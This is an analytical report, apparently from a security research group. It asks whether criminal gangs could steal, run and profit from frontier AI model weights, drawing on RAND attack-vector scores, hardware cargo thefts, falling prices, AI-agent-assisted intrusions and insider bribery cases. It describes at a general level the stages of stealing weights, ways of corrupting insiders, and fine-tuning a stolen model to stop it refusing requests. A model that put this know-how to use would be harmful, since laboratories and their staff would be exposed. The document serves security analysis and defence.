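Getting a stolen model to work could be harder than paying for the hardware. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also gets its architecture and can run it with free, well-documented software. A closed model may depend on its developer's private software, or on chips that are not available to others. A thief who took only the weights would have to reconstruct the missing parts. A few good engineers could probably do this in weeks or months, especially with help from a capable open model, but every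 month of delay matters because of price, as discussed below.

One copy of a model is enough for many crimes. Running on a single server, it can handle dozens of requests at a time, which would serve a fraud operation or a small team of hackers. A group would need far more hardware to do what a laboratory does with its models. A thousand copies of a one-terabyte model need 8,000 accelerators, which would cost $280 million to buy or about $17.5 million a month to rent. They would draw about 12 megawatts, and the group would have to run a data centre.

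This requirement is getting easier to meet. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute now supports more agents. A group might also use hijacked cloud accounts or stolen hardware.

### The thefts of data-centre equipment

Organised crews have been stealing AI hardware on a large scale in the United States, mostly from lorries. Industry leaders and investigators told NBC that thefts in transit had cost more than $100 million since June 2026. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes two cases. In one, a driver rammed an unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a data-centre site in Georgia. The trailer was found a few days later with $13 million of its cargo missing. In the other, a $10 million server rack bound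 for Texas disappeared after a similar collision, and its GPS tracker had been tampered with.

Other crews pose as the real haulier to collect a load. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* (2026) describes thieves doing this with hacked freight accounts and fake driver identities. The largest single loss in these reports is $38 million of equipment stolen in Reno, Nevada, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*.

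The totals are uncertain. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, reports that Overhaul, a supply chain security company, has counted more than $150 million in AI cargo losses since it began tracking them. That figure covers a different period from NBC's. Brink, in *Cargo thieves are following the AI boom*, warns that many cargo thefts go unreported and that police forces classify them differently. For comparison, cargo theft of all kinds came to $725 million in 2025.

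What is known about the buyers suggests that the thieves steal the hardware to resell it. In *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026), David Warrick, an executive at Overhaul, says the thieves belong to international rings with contacts among drivers and warehouse staff. He says they smuggle the goods to countries such as China, Russia and Iran, where American export bans make AI hardware scarce. The black-market price of one Nvidia workstation chip more than doubled in China in the first half of 2026. Warrick's company sells protection against such thefts, so it has an interest in making the thieves seem formidable, but the prices give the thieves an obvious motive.

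In late September 2026, thieves took two trailers from the warehouse of PlusAI, a Californian company that develops self-driving lorries. One trailer carried Nvidia's logo, which seems to be why the thieves targeted them. They broke in, found about 40,000 pounds of sand that PlusAI used as test weight, and abandoned both trailers.

Nothing in this reporting suggests that a crew kept the equipment to run AI. The thieves may also supply only a small part of the black market. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's stock of compute, but Rogelberg notes that Epoch AI did not attribute those chips to cargo theft.

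The thefts show that a criminal group could get the hardware to run a stolen model. If the $13 million load in Georgia had consisted entirely of chips at $35,000 each, it would have held about 370, enough to run 46 copies of a one-terabyte model. Some of the cargo was probably other equipment, though, and modern server racks often need liquid cooling and an industrial power supply. The thefts yielded far too little hardware to build a frontier model. All the equipment that thieves took between June and October was worth $100 million, about a quarter of one per cent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

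### Why a thief falls behind

A group with a few chips can adapt a stolen model to its own work by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples of the tasks the group wants done. This takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training. Fine-tuning can make the model better at one kind of fraud or stop it from refusing requests, but it does not produce the next generation of the model, which the laboratory that lost the weights will be working on.

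The main obstacle is compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the growth of compute, for both training and running models, the key to progress in AI. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's growth continued at that rate and a thief's budget stayed the same, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to the thief's would grow sixteenfold in two years.

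A thief also cannot recover the full training data and tasks from the weights in order to train a better model. A laboratory collects data, pays experts to write more, and has its models practise on tasks with answers that a computer can check. The weights do not show why the researchers chose one method over another, or which ideas they tried and dropped. Stolen research files could fill some of these gaps, but the thief would still need people who could use them.

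The most serious counter-argument is that a stolen model might do the research itself. AI already writes much of the leading laboratories' code. If a model could replace their researchers entirely, a thief would not need to recruit skilled people to improve it, and the shortage of such people would no longer be a safeguard.

Current models do not quite match human employees. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. This is indirect evidence about AI research, because Epoch AI mostly does analysis and does not train frontier models. Models are also improving quickly.

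Even a perfect artificial researcher would need compute for its experiments. If a gang spent $10 million a year on compute and the laboratory spent $40 billion, an experiment that took the laboratory an hour on all its chips would take the gang 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months. The laboratory would also have the same artificial researchers, and soon better ones. If research came to depend only on compute, a theft would help a rival company or a government with large data centres much more than it would help a gang.

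### How quickly a stolen model loses value

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found prices falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. It cites another that measured a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of mathematics problems (MATH 500) and a 3.23-fold fall on a harder set (AIME 2024).

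If prices fall r-fold a year, the price after t months is the original price divided by r to the power t/12. That gives the following prices for the abilities of a model stolen today, as a share of their price on the day of the theft:

| Yearly fall in price | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 68% | 46% | 31% |
| 13-fold | 43% | 18% | 8% |
| 24.5-fold | 34% | 12% | 4% |

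At the middle rate, the price halves about every three and a quarter months. If a thief takes half a year to find a buyer, the buyer could by then get what the thief is selling legally for less than a third of its original price.

A criminal buyer may care more about privacy than price, since a legal service can monitor its users and close their accounts. A stolen model keeps this advantage however cheap legal services become, but loses it once someone publishes an equally good open-weight model. That currently takes about four months on Epoch AI's index and perhaps eight on tests that developers cannot prepare for. A gang that needed three months to get a stolen model working would therefore have between one and five months to use it before others could download an equally good one.

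Open models that run on a home graphics card trail the frontier by no more than about a year on the broad tests in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A group that waits that long may therefore not need a server to run a model comparable to today's best. The lag could be much longer in the particular skills that a gang wants, such as finding unknown flaws in software.

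A gang could make the advantage last by using the model during those few months to find valuable flaws and keeping them for later. An unrepaired flaw is still useful after the model used to find it has become ordinary. The model would also lose value more slowly if the developers of the best open models stopped publishing their weights.

### What Aum Shinrikyo could and could not build

Money and equipment do not guarantee that a secret technical project will work. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo underground, had both, and its weapons programmes are unusually well documented. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) studied them in *Aum Shinrikyo* with the help of senior insiders, some of whom they interviewed on death row.

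The sect had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its leaders included a physicist who had worked in research at a steel company, a virologist from Kyoto University, a physician and a chemist with a master's degree. The sect recruited many of its members at universities where its founder, Shoko Asahara, gave lectures.

Its biological programme failed. From 1990 the sect made perhaps hundreds of tonnes of liquid that it believed contained botulinum toxin, and it later tried to produce anthrax. It sprayed both around Tokyo without killing anyone. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. The man in charge had trained on viruses but was working with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said in a talk quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical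 Terrorism Threat* (2011).

The chemical programme went better, but only at laboratory scale. The chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, worked from published literature and made 10 to 20 grams of the nerve agent sarin within about a month of setting up his equipment. Asahara's deputies then ordered 70 tonnes. The sect assigned about 100 people to a factory that cost an estimated $30 million, including its contents. According to Danzig and colleagues, the factory never produced any sarin. The sect's physician blamed managers for trying to enlarge a laboratory process without redesigning it. Pipes leaked, a reaction vessel overflowed, and the sect failed to recruit an experienced Russian engineer. The sarin that killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and thirteen in Tokyo in 1995 came from laboratories.

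Secrecy caused many of these failures. The sect could not advertise for specialists as an ordinary employer can, so it gave each job to whichever trusted member seemed closest to qualified. It built its own sprayers, partly to avoid attention, and they clogged, burst and caught fire. It could not ask an outsider why an attack had failed, so the virologist blamed the sprayers while others blamed the bacteria.

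Rank made matters worse, because Tsuchiya was a junior member and his superiors made him use a production method he considered inferior. The virologist was senior because of his religious standing and his success at fundraising, and his programme continued despite its failures.

The police did little to investigate the sect, but they still disrupted it. In 1990 they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the sect dismantled its weapons work because it feared a raid. In January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the sect's compound, and the sect destroyed most of its stock. It then made the sarin for the Tokyo attack in a hurry, at about half the purity of the batch it had used in Matsumoto.

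*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) treats the sect's failure as a sign that biological attacks on this scale are harder than many people claim. Danzig and colleagues were less reassured, because the sect kept trying and corrected some of its mistakes. The physician believed the sect would have reached mass production within a few years. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig and colleagues' research, attributes the biological failures as much to the sect's bungling as to the difficulty of the task, so a better-run group might succeed where the sect failed.

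Running a stolen model resembles Tsuchiya's laboratory work more than the factory. Much of the necessary knowledge is in public documents, and a small team can do the work and test the result in minutes, whereas the sect never found out exactly what was wrong with its bacteria. Copying a model does not degrade it, so the group would not have to scale up a delicate process. Training a new frontier model is more like running the factory. It takes a large staff, equipment that has to run for months, and managers who will listen to a junior engineer with bad news, so a violent sect whose leader nobody may contradict is poorly suited to it.

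Criminal businesses have a better record with technology they can buy in parts. From about 2006 the Zetas, a Mexican cartel, and their allies built a private radio network across much of the country. It used commercial radios, antennas on hills and towers, and repeaters, some solar-powered, to relay signals. Members used it to report the movements of soldiers and police without relying on mobile phones. In late 2011 the Mexican army said it had seized 167 antennas, 155 repeaters and more than 1,400 radios in four northern states. Jose Luis Del Toro Estrada, who had set up much of the system, pleaded guilty to drug charges in a US court.

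The cartel seems to have solved its shortage of skills partly by force. The Mexican news site Animal Político reported in 2012 that at least 36 engineers and technicians had disappeared over four years, and that criminals were suspected of forcing some of them to work on communications. This remains a suspicion in most cases. The radio network used proven technology, had an immediate use, and could keep working when one antenna broke. Running a stolen model on a few servers would be a similar project. Advancing the frontier of AI would be more like inventing a better radio, which the cartel did not have to do.

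### A world in which many people could build AGI

These comparisons depend on current costs, which are falling. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, written for the research group AI Impacts, considers what would happen if a very large number of people could build dangerous AGI before anyone could build a safe one. Bergal thought this especially likely under four conditions:

- safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI;
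- progress depends more on software than on compute;
- individuals' access to compute grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is a more direct extension of existing methods than safe AGI;
- organisations cannot keep software secret for long, because their security is poor or because others will go as far as extorting information from researchers.

Bergal reasoned from the state of the field in 2020, when large organisations made most of the advances but smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. In a second version of the scenario, someone builds a safe AGI first, but it cannot protect the world from the unsafe ones that soon follow. Bergal presented the argument as an intuition and was unsure whether it described a separate class of risk.

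The condition about compute has held up worst. A company that spends $40 billion a year on compute does not believe software alone decides the race. The conditions about secrecy and individuals' access to compute look stronger, since open models follow the leading models within months and some run on home computers. But those open models mostly come from well-funded companies. Small groups can get a strong model because someone else has paid to train it and given it away.

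Someone else would also probably get to AGI first, because the richest companies could afford to build it before a gang could. Suppose the first AGI costs $1 billion to train and the cost of matching it falls fourfold a year, as the cost of training a similar model has recently done. The cost would take five years to fall to about $1 million, and the leaders would have had AGI all that time. The gang would not decide the outcome of the race, because the leaders could already have used a safe AGI to strengthen the world's defences, or an unsafe one might already have done its damage.

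This objection is weaker if the leaders hold back. A careful company might be able to build an AGI but decide not to because it could not make the system safe. The first to build one would then be whoever cared least about safety among those who could afford it, and more groups would be able to afford it every year. The objection also doesn't answer Bergal's second version, because being first helps little if attack is much easier than defence.

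The five-year figure also depends on each group having to train its own system. If a company published the weights of an AGI, or a thief leaked them, everyone else would only have to pay for the chips to run it. If open models keep following closed ones as closely as they have recently, an AGI with public weights could appear within a year of the first AGI.

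## Breaking in from outside to copy a model or research files

Most criminal hacking groups have tools and experience but nobody inside a laboratory, so they would have to break in over a network. They can try this from another continent, with little risk of arrest if their own government does not pursue them. The theft has several stages, and the laboratory may stop it at any of them.

### From the first account to the file

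The group first needs a way in, such as an employee's account, a server connected to the internet, or a product the laboratory bought from a supplier. Getting in often does not require exceptional programming skill, because someone gives a password to a convincing impostor or leaves it where others can find it.

The first account a group breaks into seldom has permission to open anything valuable, so the group collects more passwords and moves from system to system until it reaches those that the model developers use. It then has to find the files. Research notes may be scattered over thousands of documents, code repositories and chat channels, while the weights are kept in storage and on the servers that run the model. Finally, the group has to get a copy out before the security team notices and cuts the connection.

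Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* divides a real operation into similar phases: choosing targets, mapping their systems, finding flaws, collecting passwords and moving through the network, gathering data, and documenting the results for handover. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but no court has confirmed this. A criminal gang would go through much the same phases with fewer people.

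File size matters most at the last stage, when the intruder copies the files out. Copying a one-terabyte model over a connection that carries a billion bits a second would take about two and a quarter hours. If the laboratory limited unexplained outgoing traffic to 10 gigabytes a day, the copy would take 100 days, and a five-terabyte model would take 500. A 100-kilobyte research memo would take less than a thousandth of a second over the same connection. A limit on traffic also wouldn't stop someone from reading the memo on a screen and remembering the main idea.

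The size of a model's weights protects them only if the laboratory monitors the connections a thief would use. AI companies move huge amounts of data every day, so a terabyte could pass unnoticed. But RAND points out that most people who use a model at work do not need to read its full weights, so a laboratory can let them send requests to the model without letting them copy the file. It cannot protect research notes this way, because its researchers have to read them.

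A stolen weights file is valuable as it is, but stolen research notes have to be sorted. A thief who copies 100,000 internal messages still has to work out which ones contain an important discovery and which describe a failed idea. A gang without AI researchers might miss the best material. AI makes this sorting easier, and the attackers in the espionage campaign used Anthropic's model Claude to pick out useful intelligence from the data they had collected.

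### How RAND estimated the chances

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public estimates of what each kind of attacker can do. The researchers interviewed 32 experts: six government security specialists, six people from the information security industry, fourteen senior employees of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

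The study lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, in nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and other credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and getting round that system. The other five cover attacks on AI software, unusual ways to reach data (such as wiretaps), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and placing agents as job candidates. Nevo and colleagues found real examples of the vast majority of the vectors. They included the few others because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, or because several experts knew of cases that were not public.

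The experts helped to score each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker:

| Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% |
| 2 | 20–40% |
| 3 | 40–60% |
| 4 | 60–80% |
| 5 | More than 80% |

The next table gives some of the scores for a lone professional (OC2), a crime syndicate or similar attacker (OC3), and a standard operation by a capable state (OC4).

| Attack vector | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 |
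|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking people into giving access) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Widening access after getting in | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single unknown software flaw | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Attacking through services or equipment the target uses | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding an extra, less secure copy of the data | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Having a large supply of unknown flaws | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Reaching a network cut off from the internet | 1 | 2 | 2 |
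| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Of the 33 vectors other than human intelligence, eleven score 4 or 5 for OC3 and seven score 1. Criminals do well at tricking employees, exploiting software flaws and attacking through suppliers, but badly when an attack needs force or secret tools built up over years. A syndicate can probably find one unknown flaw, for example, but is unlikely to have a stock of them to replace each one the laboratory repairs.

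These scores are rough summaries of opinion. Nevo and colleagues showed the experts tentative scores, asked for corrections and held workshops, but most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and the three weaker classes of attacker, so the OC3 scores for social engineering and software flaws are probably among the more reliable. They disagreed more about physical attacks and suppliers. On attacks specific to AI, most agreed only that the uncertainty was large.

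A gang's chance of completing a theft from a well-defended laboratory should also be lower than the scores suggest, for three reasons. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with widely available security, plus any particular defence that the vector is about overcoming. Each score describes the most capable actor in the class, so a typical gang would do worse. Success means only that one step brought the attacker closer to the weights.

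However, Nevo and colleagues thought their assessments might understate the threat, because attackers invent new methods and many attacks never become public. The scores also reflect whether an attacker would be willing to carry out the attack. This may partly explain why an armed break-in scores so low, since a gang that wants money has little reason to risk a gunfight. Terrorists may accept that risk, but they would still have to find the right machines, defeat any encryption and escape with a usable copy.

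### From one step to a whole theft

Suppose a theft needs three steps, each with a score of 4, and success at one step does not change the chance of success at the next. The steps are then independent, and the chances multiply:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

The whole theft has about a 22 to 51 per cent chance of succeeding, even though each step is more likely than not to succeed. With five such steps, the chance falls to between 8 and 33 per cent. A laboratory therefore gains from several layers of protection even if none of them is very strong.

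In practice the steps are probably not independent. A company that neglects one protection often neglects others, and a team that is good enough to get in is probably good at the later stages too. Suppose each of three steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time against half of all companies and 50 per cent of the time against the rest. The chance of completing all three is the average of 0.9³ and 0.5³, which is 43 per cent. Treating the steps as independent, each with the average success rate of 70 per cent, would give only 34 per cent. Alarms lower the chance of success, because a clumsy first step that alerts the security team makes every later step harder.

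Repeated attempts also add up. Suppose twenty groups each try once, and each has a 5 per cent chance of completing the theft. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64 per cent. A laboratory could therefore be fairly safe from any particular gang and still more likely than not to lose its model to one of them.

That figure may be too high, because all twenty groups might depend on the same weakness. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the laboratory has a weakness that gives each group a 20 per cent chance of success, and that otherwise nobody can get in. Each attempt still has a 5 per cent chance of success overall, but the chance that at least one group succeeds is about 25 per cent, because in three cases out of four they all fail. The laboratory may also reduce the risk by repairing a weakness after an early attempt reveals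 it. However, attackers also learn, and they may sell one another the passwords they find.

### What AI agents have changed since 2024

The scores in *Securing AI Model Weights* describe what attackers could do in 2024. Nevo and colleagues warned that some attack vectors, including social engineering, could change very quickly. Since then, AI agents have taken over work that a syndicate used to need several people to do.

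In September 2026, Google described a group that broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then used a team of AI agents to collect thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). Google's investigators suspect that the group was motivated by money. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the group built its system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents dealt with technical problems without a human operator.

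In a theft from a laboratory, this speed matters at the second stage, when the group is widening its access. A security team that reviews its alerts each morning could find that the attackers had finished the night before. But the agents were collecting credentials from many organisations, which is easier than getting a particular set from a company that guards it well.

Small groups can now get such tools fairly easily. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that restricted access and high costs were becoming less of a barrier. Open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading closed models, and underground markets were selling AI-powered hacking services and models without safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found that the people behind the operations Anthropic had observed ranged from state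 services to lone individuals, and noted that anyone can download software that organises agents for hacking.

On 22 September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency found that AI agents work faster than human attackers who lack such tools, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run.

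The NCSC also found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The activity was easy to detect, and ordinary good security could have prevented nearly all of it. This is more reassuring for a laboratory with a strong security team than for a small supplier with weak security. An easily detected attack can work against thousands of ordinary companies because some of them do not monitor their systems, but a group that needs hours or days to copy weights has to stay hidden. The agency warned that future tools might be designed to avoid detection.

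Japan has seen an even sharper rise. Its data protection regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first half of October 2026, compared with 303 in the whole of September and 1,256 in the year to March, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from 10 a day in September. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site Nippon.com, links many of the attacks to AI tools. But the figures are only a count of reports, and a flaw in one widely used product could also cause a sudden jump. The victims included shops, restaurants and a university, so the surge is better evidence about ordinary companies than about AI laboratories.

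Two developments in 2026 are more worrying for well-defended targets. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described an attacker using a previously unknown software flaw with attack code that Google believed AI had developed, the first such case it had found. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering the flaw first. On 1 December, the NCSC said that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Nobody had planted a flaw in the test for the models to find. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

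A test is easier than an attack on a real laboratory in at least one respect, because the attacker can fail without consequences. A criminal also needs access to a model that good. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by the same four to eight months as in general ability, a group could have a comparable model on its own computers by about August 2027.

RAND's table can be used to estimate roughly how much agents might help a lone attacker. Suppose a theft from an average technology company requires tricking an employee, widening access and finding one unknown flaw. Using the middle of each range, a lone professional has a 70, 50 and 30 per cent chance of completing these steps, or about 10 per cent for all three. A syndicate has a 90, 90 and 70 per cent chance, or about 57 per cent for all three. If agents raised one person to the level of a syndicate, that person's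 chance of success would rise more than fivefold. The evidence so far suggests that agents provide a syndicate's speed and manpower more reliably than its ability to stay hidden.

Defenders are using AI as well. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, the operating system most servers run on, fixed more than a thousand in one month. AI laboratories can also use their best models on their own systems before anyone outside has access to them. Unknown flaws have become easier to find but may not stay unknown for long, so a group that plans to spend months inside a laboratory's systems may have to replace its tools during that time.

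### Leaks and break-ins so far

RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that had leaked irretrievably by 2024. The first was LLaMA, which Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The person has never been publicly identified, but probably got the weights from Meta as an approved applicant or from someone else who had a copy.

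The second leaked model came from the French company Mistral and appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In both cases, the developer had already given copies to outsiders and could not undo the leak because other people had downloaded the files. Neither case involved a known break-in or a criminal group seeking money.

In early 2023, a hacker copied details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum where employees discussed their work, the *New York Times* reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. The company believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, but no one has been publicly charged. This is the closest known case to the theft of algorithmic secrets by an outside non-state actor, and it fits the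 expectation that research ideas are easier to steal than model weights.

Criminals have broken into other large technology companies. Nevo and colleagues cite Lapsus$, an extortion group that stole source code from Microsoft in 2022 and also attacked the chip maker Nvidia. In 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks. Lapsus$ relied heavily on deceiving employees and obtaining their passwords, the methods at which RAND's experts rated OC3 attackers highest. Its success shows that young criminals can break into a rich and technically skilled company, though source code is much smaller than a frontier model.

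Attacks through suppliers have since become a serious threat to AI companies. The Hacker News describes how a financially motivated group called TeamPCP tampered with software components that developers download from public sites. The altered components stole users' passwords, and the group then sold these or worked with extortion gangs. The group also targeted AI coding assistants. A single altered component can reach thousands of companies, including AI laboratories that have never heard of the group.

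One reported victim was Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training data for AI laboratories. In spring 2026 Mercor confirmed a breach connected with LiteLLM, a popular open-source tool for linking software to AI models. TeamPCP was suspected of compromising the tool. A group using the Lapsus$ name claimed to have taken a large amount of Mercor's data, but Mercor did not confirm the claim. Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor. A supplier like this does not normally hold a frontier model's weights, but its files could show what a laboratory is teaching its models and how it judges their answers.

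Other supplier breaches have exposed less. In November 2025 OpenAI told customers that an attacker had copied names, email addresses and other account details from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website. The attacker did not reach OpenAI's own systems. Such details are mainly useful for deceiving people in a later attack.

Extortion gangs have begun to steal AI models from ordinary companies. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) describes cases from the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers took models, source code and research. According to Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026), criminals stole a healthcare company's own AI model in one case, and code and model scripts from an AI media company in another. They used the material to demand money in both cases. However, a healthcare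 company's model is likely to be smaller and less closely guarded than a frontier model.

There is no known, publicly confirmed case of a criminal or terrorist group stealing the weights of a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft by anyone as of December 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group said in its February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that it had not seen direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat actors (skilled intruders who are usually state-linked). The criminal cases Google described in September involved other kinds of companies.

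The lack of a confirmed case is stronger evidence against some kinds of theft than others. If a gang had published a leading model, people would have noticed within days, as they did when LLaMA leaked. A gang that demanded a ransom might also have made its threat public to put pressure on the developer. But if a gang had sold the weights quietly to one buyer, neither side would have had a reason to disclose the sale, and the developer might not know that a copy existed.

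## Infiltrating a laboratory through its staff, applicants and investors

A laboratory's employees already have the passwords, permissions and knowledge that an outside hacker has to steal. A criminal group can avoid much of that work by bribing or threatening an employee, or by getting its own person hired. Nevo and colleagues scored five routes through people on the same 1-to-5 scale as the technical routes.

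| Human route | Lone professional (OC2) | Syndicate (OC3) | Standard state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Access approved by the organisation's leaders | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Each score covers a single step towards obtaining the weights, so a 4 for bribery does not mean that a gang has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of stealing a frontier model.

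### How the five routes work

Bribery and cooperation cover cases where an outsider pays or persuades an employee to help. The employee may not realise anything is wrong. Nevo and colleagues give the example of an employee who is paid to try a new product, which could contain malicious software. An outsider can also encourage an employee's existing grudge or political belief. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said he did so purely for money, whereas Cuba recruited Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst, through her opposition to US policy in Central America.

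Extortion needs very little skill, because even a minor criminal can find out where an employee lives and threaten to stab them. Criminals can also threaten the employee's family, career or freedom. A patient group can create its own leverage by asking for a small, apparently harmless favour, such as a copy of one file, and then threatening to report the employee for it.

In candidate placement, the group recruits and trains someone before they apply for a job at the target. Two of the study's three examples are people who spied for the Soviet Union, including Kim Philby in British intelligence. The third is a Motorola engineer who took confidential documents for use in China, and none of the three cases involves a criminal syndicate.

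The last two routes go through the organisation itself. An investor or donor can make a laboratory dependent on its money and then demand access, or promote a partnership that requires the laboratory to use its software. The laboratory's leaders can also knowingly agree to provide access, often secretly and for payment.

Money from a fraudulent business has already reached a leading laboratory, though apparently as an ordinary investment. In 2022 companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested about $500 million in Anthropic. In 2023 a New York jury convicted him of defrauding FTX's customers of billions of dollars. The shares carried no voting rights, and there is no sign that he tried to use them to obtain Anthropic's secrets. An investment of that size would give much less influence today, because it would cover less than five days of Anthropic's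 recent spending on compute. A syndicate could more easily gain influence over a small supplier.

### Why a gang would rather corrupt an employee than plant one

The experts thought a syndicate about as likely as a standard state operation to succeed at bribery or extortion, but much less likely to succeed at placing a candidate. The main reason Nevo and colleagues give is the cost of placement, which takes long preparation for an uncertain chance of a job. A corrupted employee already has the job and the trust of colleagues.

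A state can spread the cost of training an agent over many targets, because companies in the same field look for similar qualifications. It can also train people years before it chooses a target. The typical crime syndicate RAND describes has $1 million and several months for an operation, which is too little time to turn someone into a credible AI researcher.

The group would also have to keep its agent loyal. OpenAI paid one engineer a base salary of $385,000 a year, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026). An agent who could earn that much legally might keep the job and stop working for the group.

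The gap between the scores is less certain than it looks, because the experts' views on human intelligence varied widely. The score for bribery also depends on how employees react when someone approaches them. Suppose a gang approaches employees one at a time until one accepts or one reports the offer, and a report ends the attempt. If each employee accepts with probability a and reports with probability r, the gang's chance of getting an accomplice is

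a / (a + r)

If 2 per cent of employees would accept an obvious bribe and 30 per cent would report it, the gang has a 6 per cent chance of success. If the offer looks like ordinary consultancy work, and 2 per cent still accept but only 1 per cent report it, the chance rises to 67 per cent. For the score of 4 to be right under these assumptions, at least three employees would have to accept for every two who reported the approach. That seems unlikely for a crude bribe from a stranger, but plausible for a disguised one.

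### What gangs have offered insiders

Criminals recruit insiders openly. In 2022 Lapsus$, the group that stole source code from Microsoft, advertised on the messaging service Telegram for employees of telecoms, software and games companies. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that a leading member had earlier offered up to $20,000 a week to insiders at American mobile networks. In 2025 someone claiming to represent the Medusa ransomware gang offered a BBC reporter 15 per cent, and later 25 per cent, of a future ransom for access to his work laptop, but he told his employer.

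Other cases give a clearer idea of the sums and what they bought:

| Target | Who was behind it | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T call-centre staff, 2012–2017 | Muhammad Fahd, a fraudster who pleaded guilty | $428,500 to one employee over five years | Nearly two million phones unlocked |
| Tesla employee, 2020 | Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian who pleaded guilty to conspiracy | $1 million offered to install malicious software | The employee reported it and the plan failed |
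| Coinbase's outsourced support staff, 2024–2025 | Unidentified criminals | $200 per photograph of customer records, according to a lawsuit | Data on about 69,000 customers, and a $20 million ransom demand that Coinbase refused |
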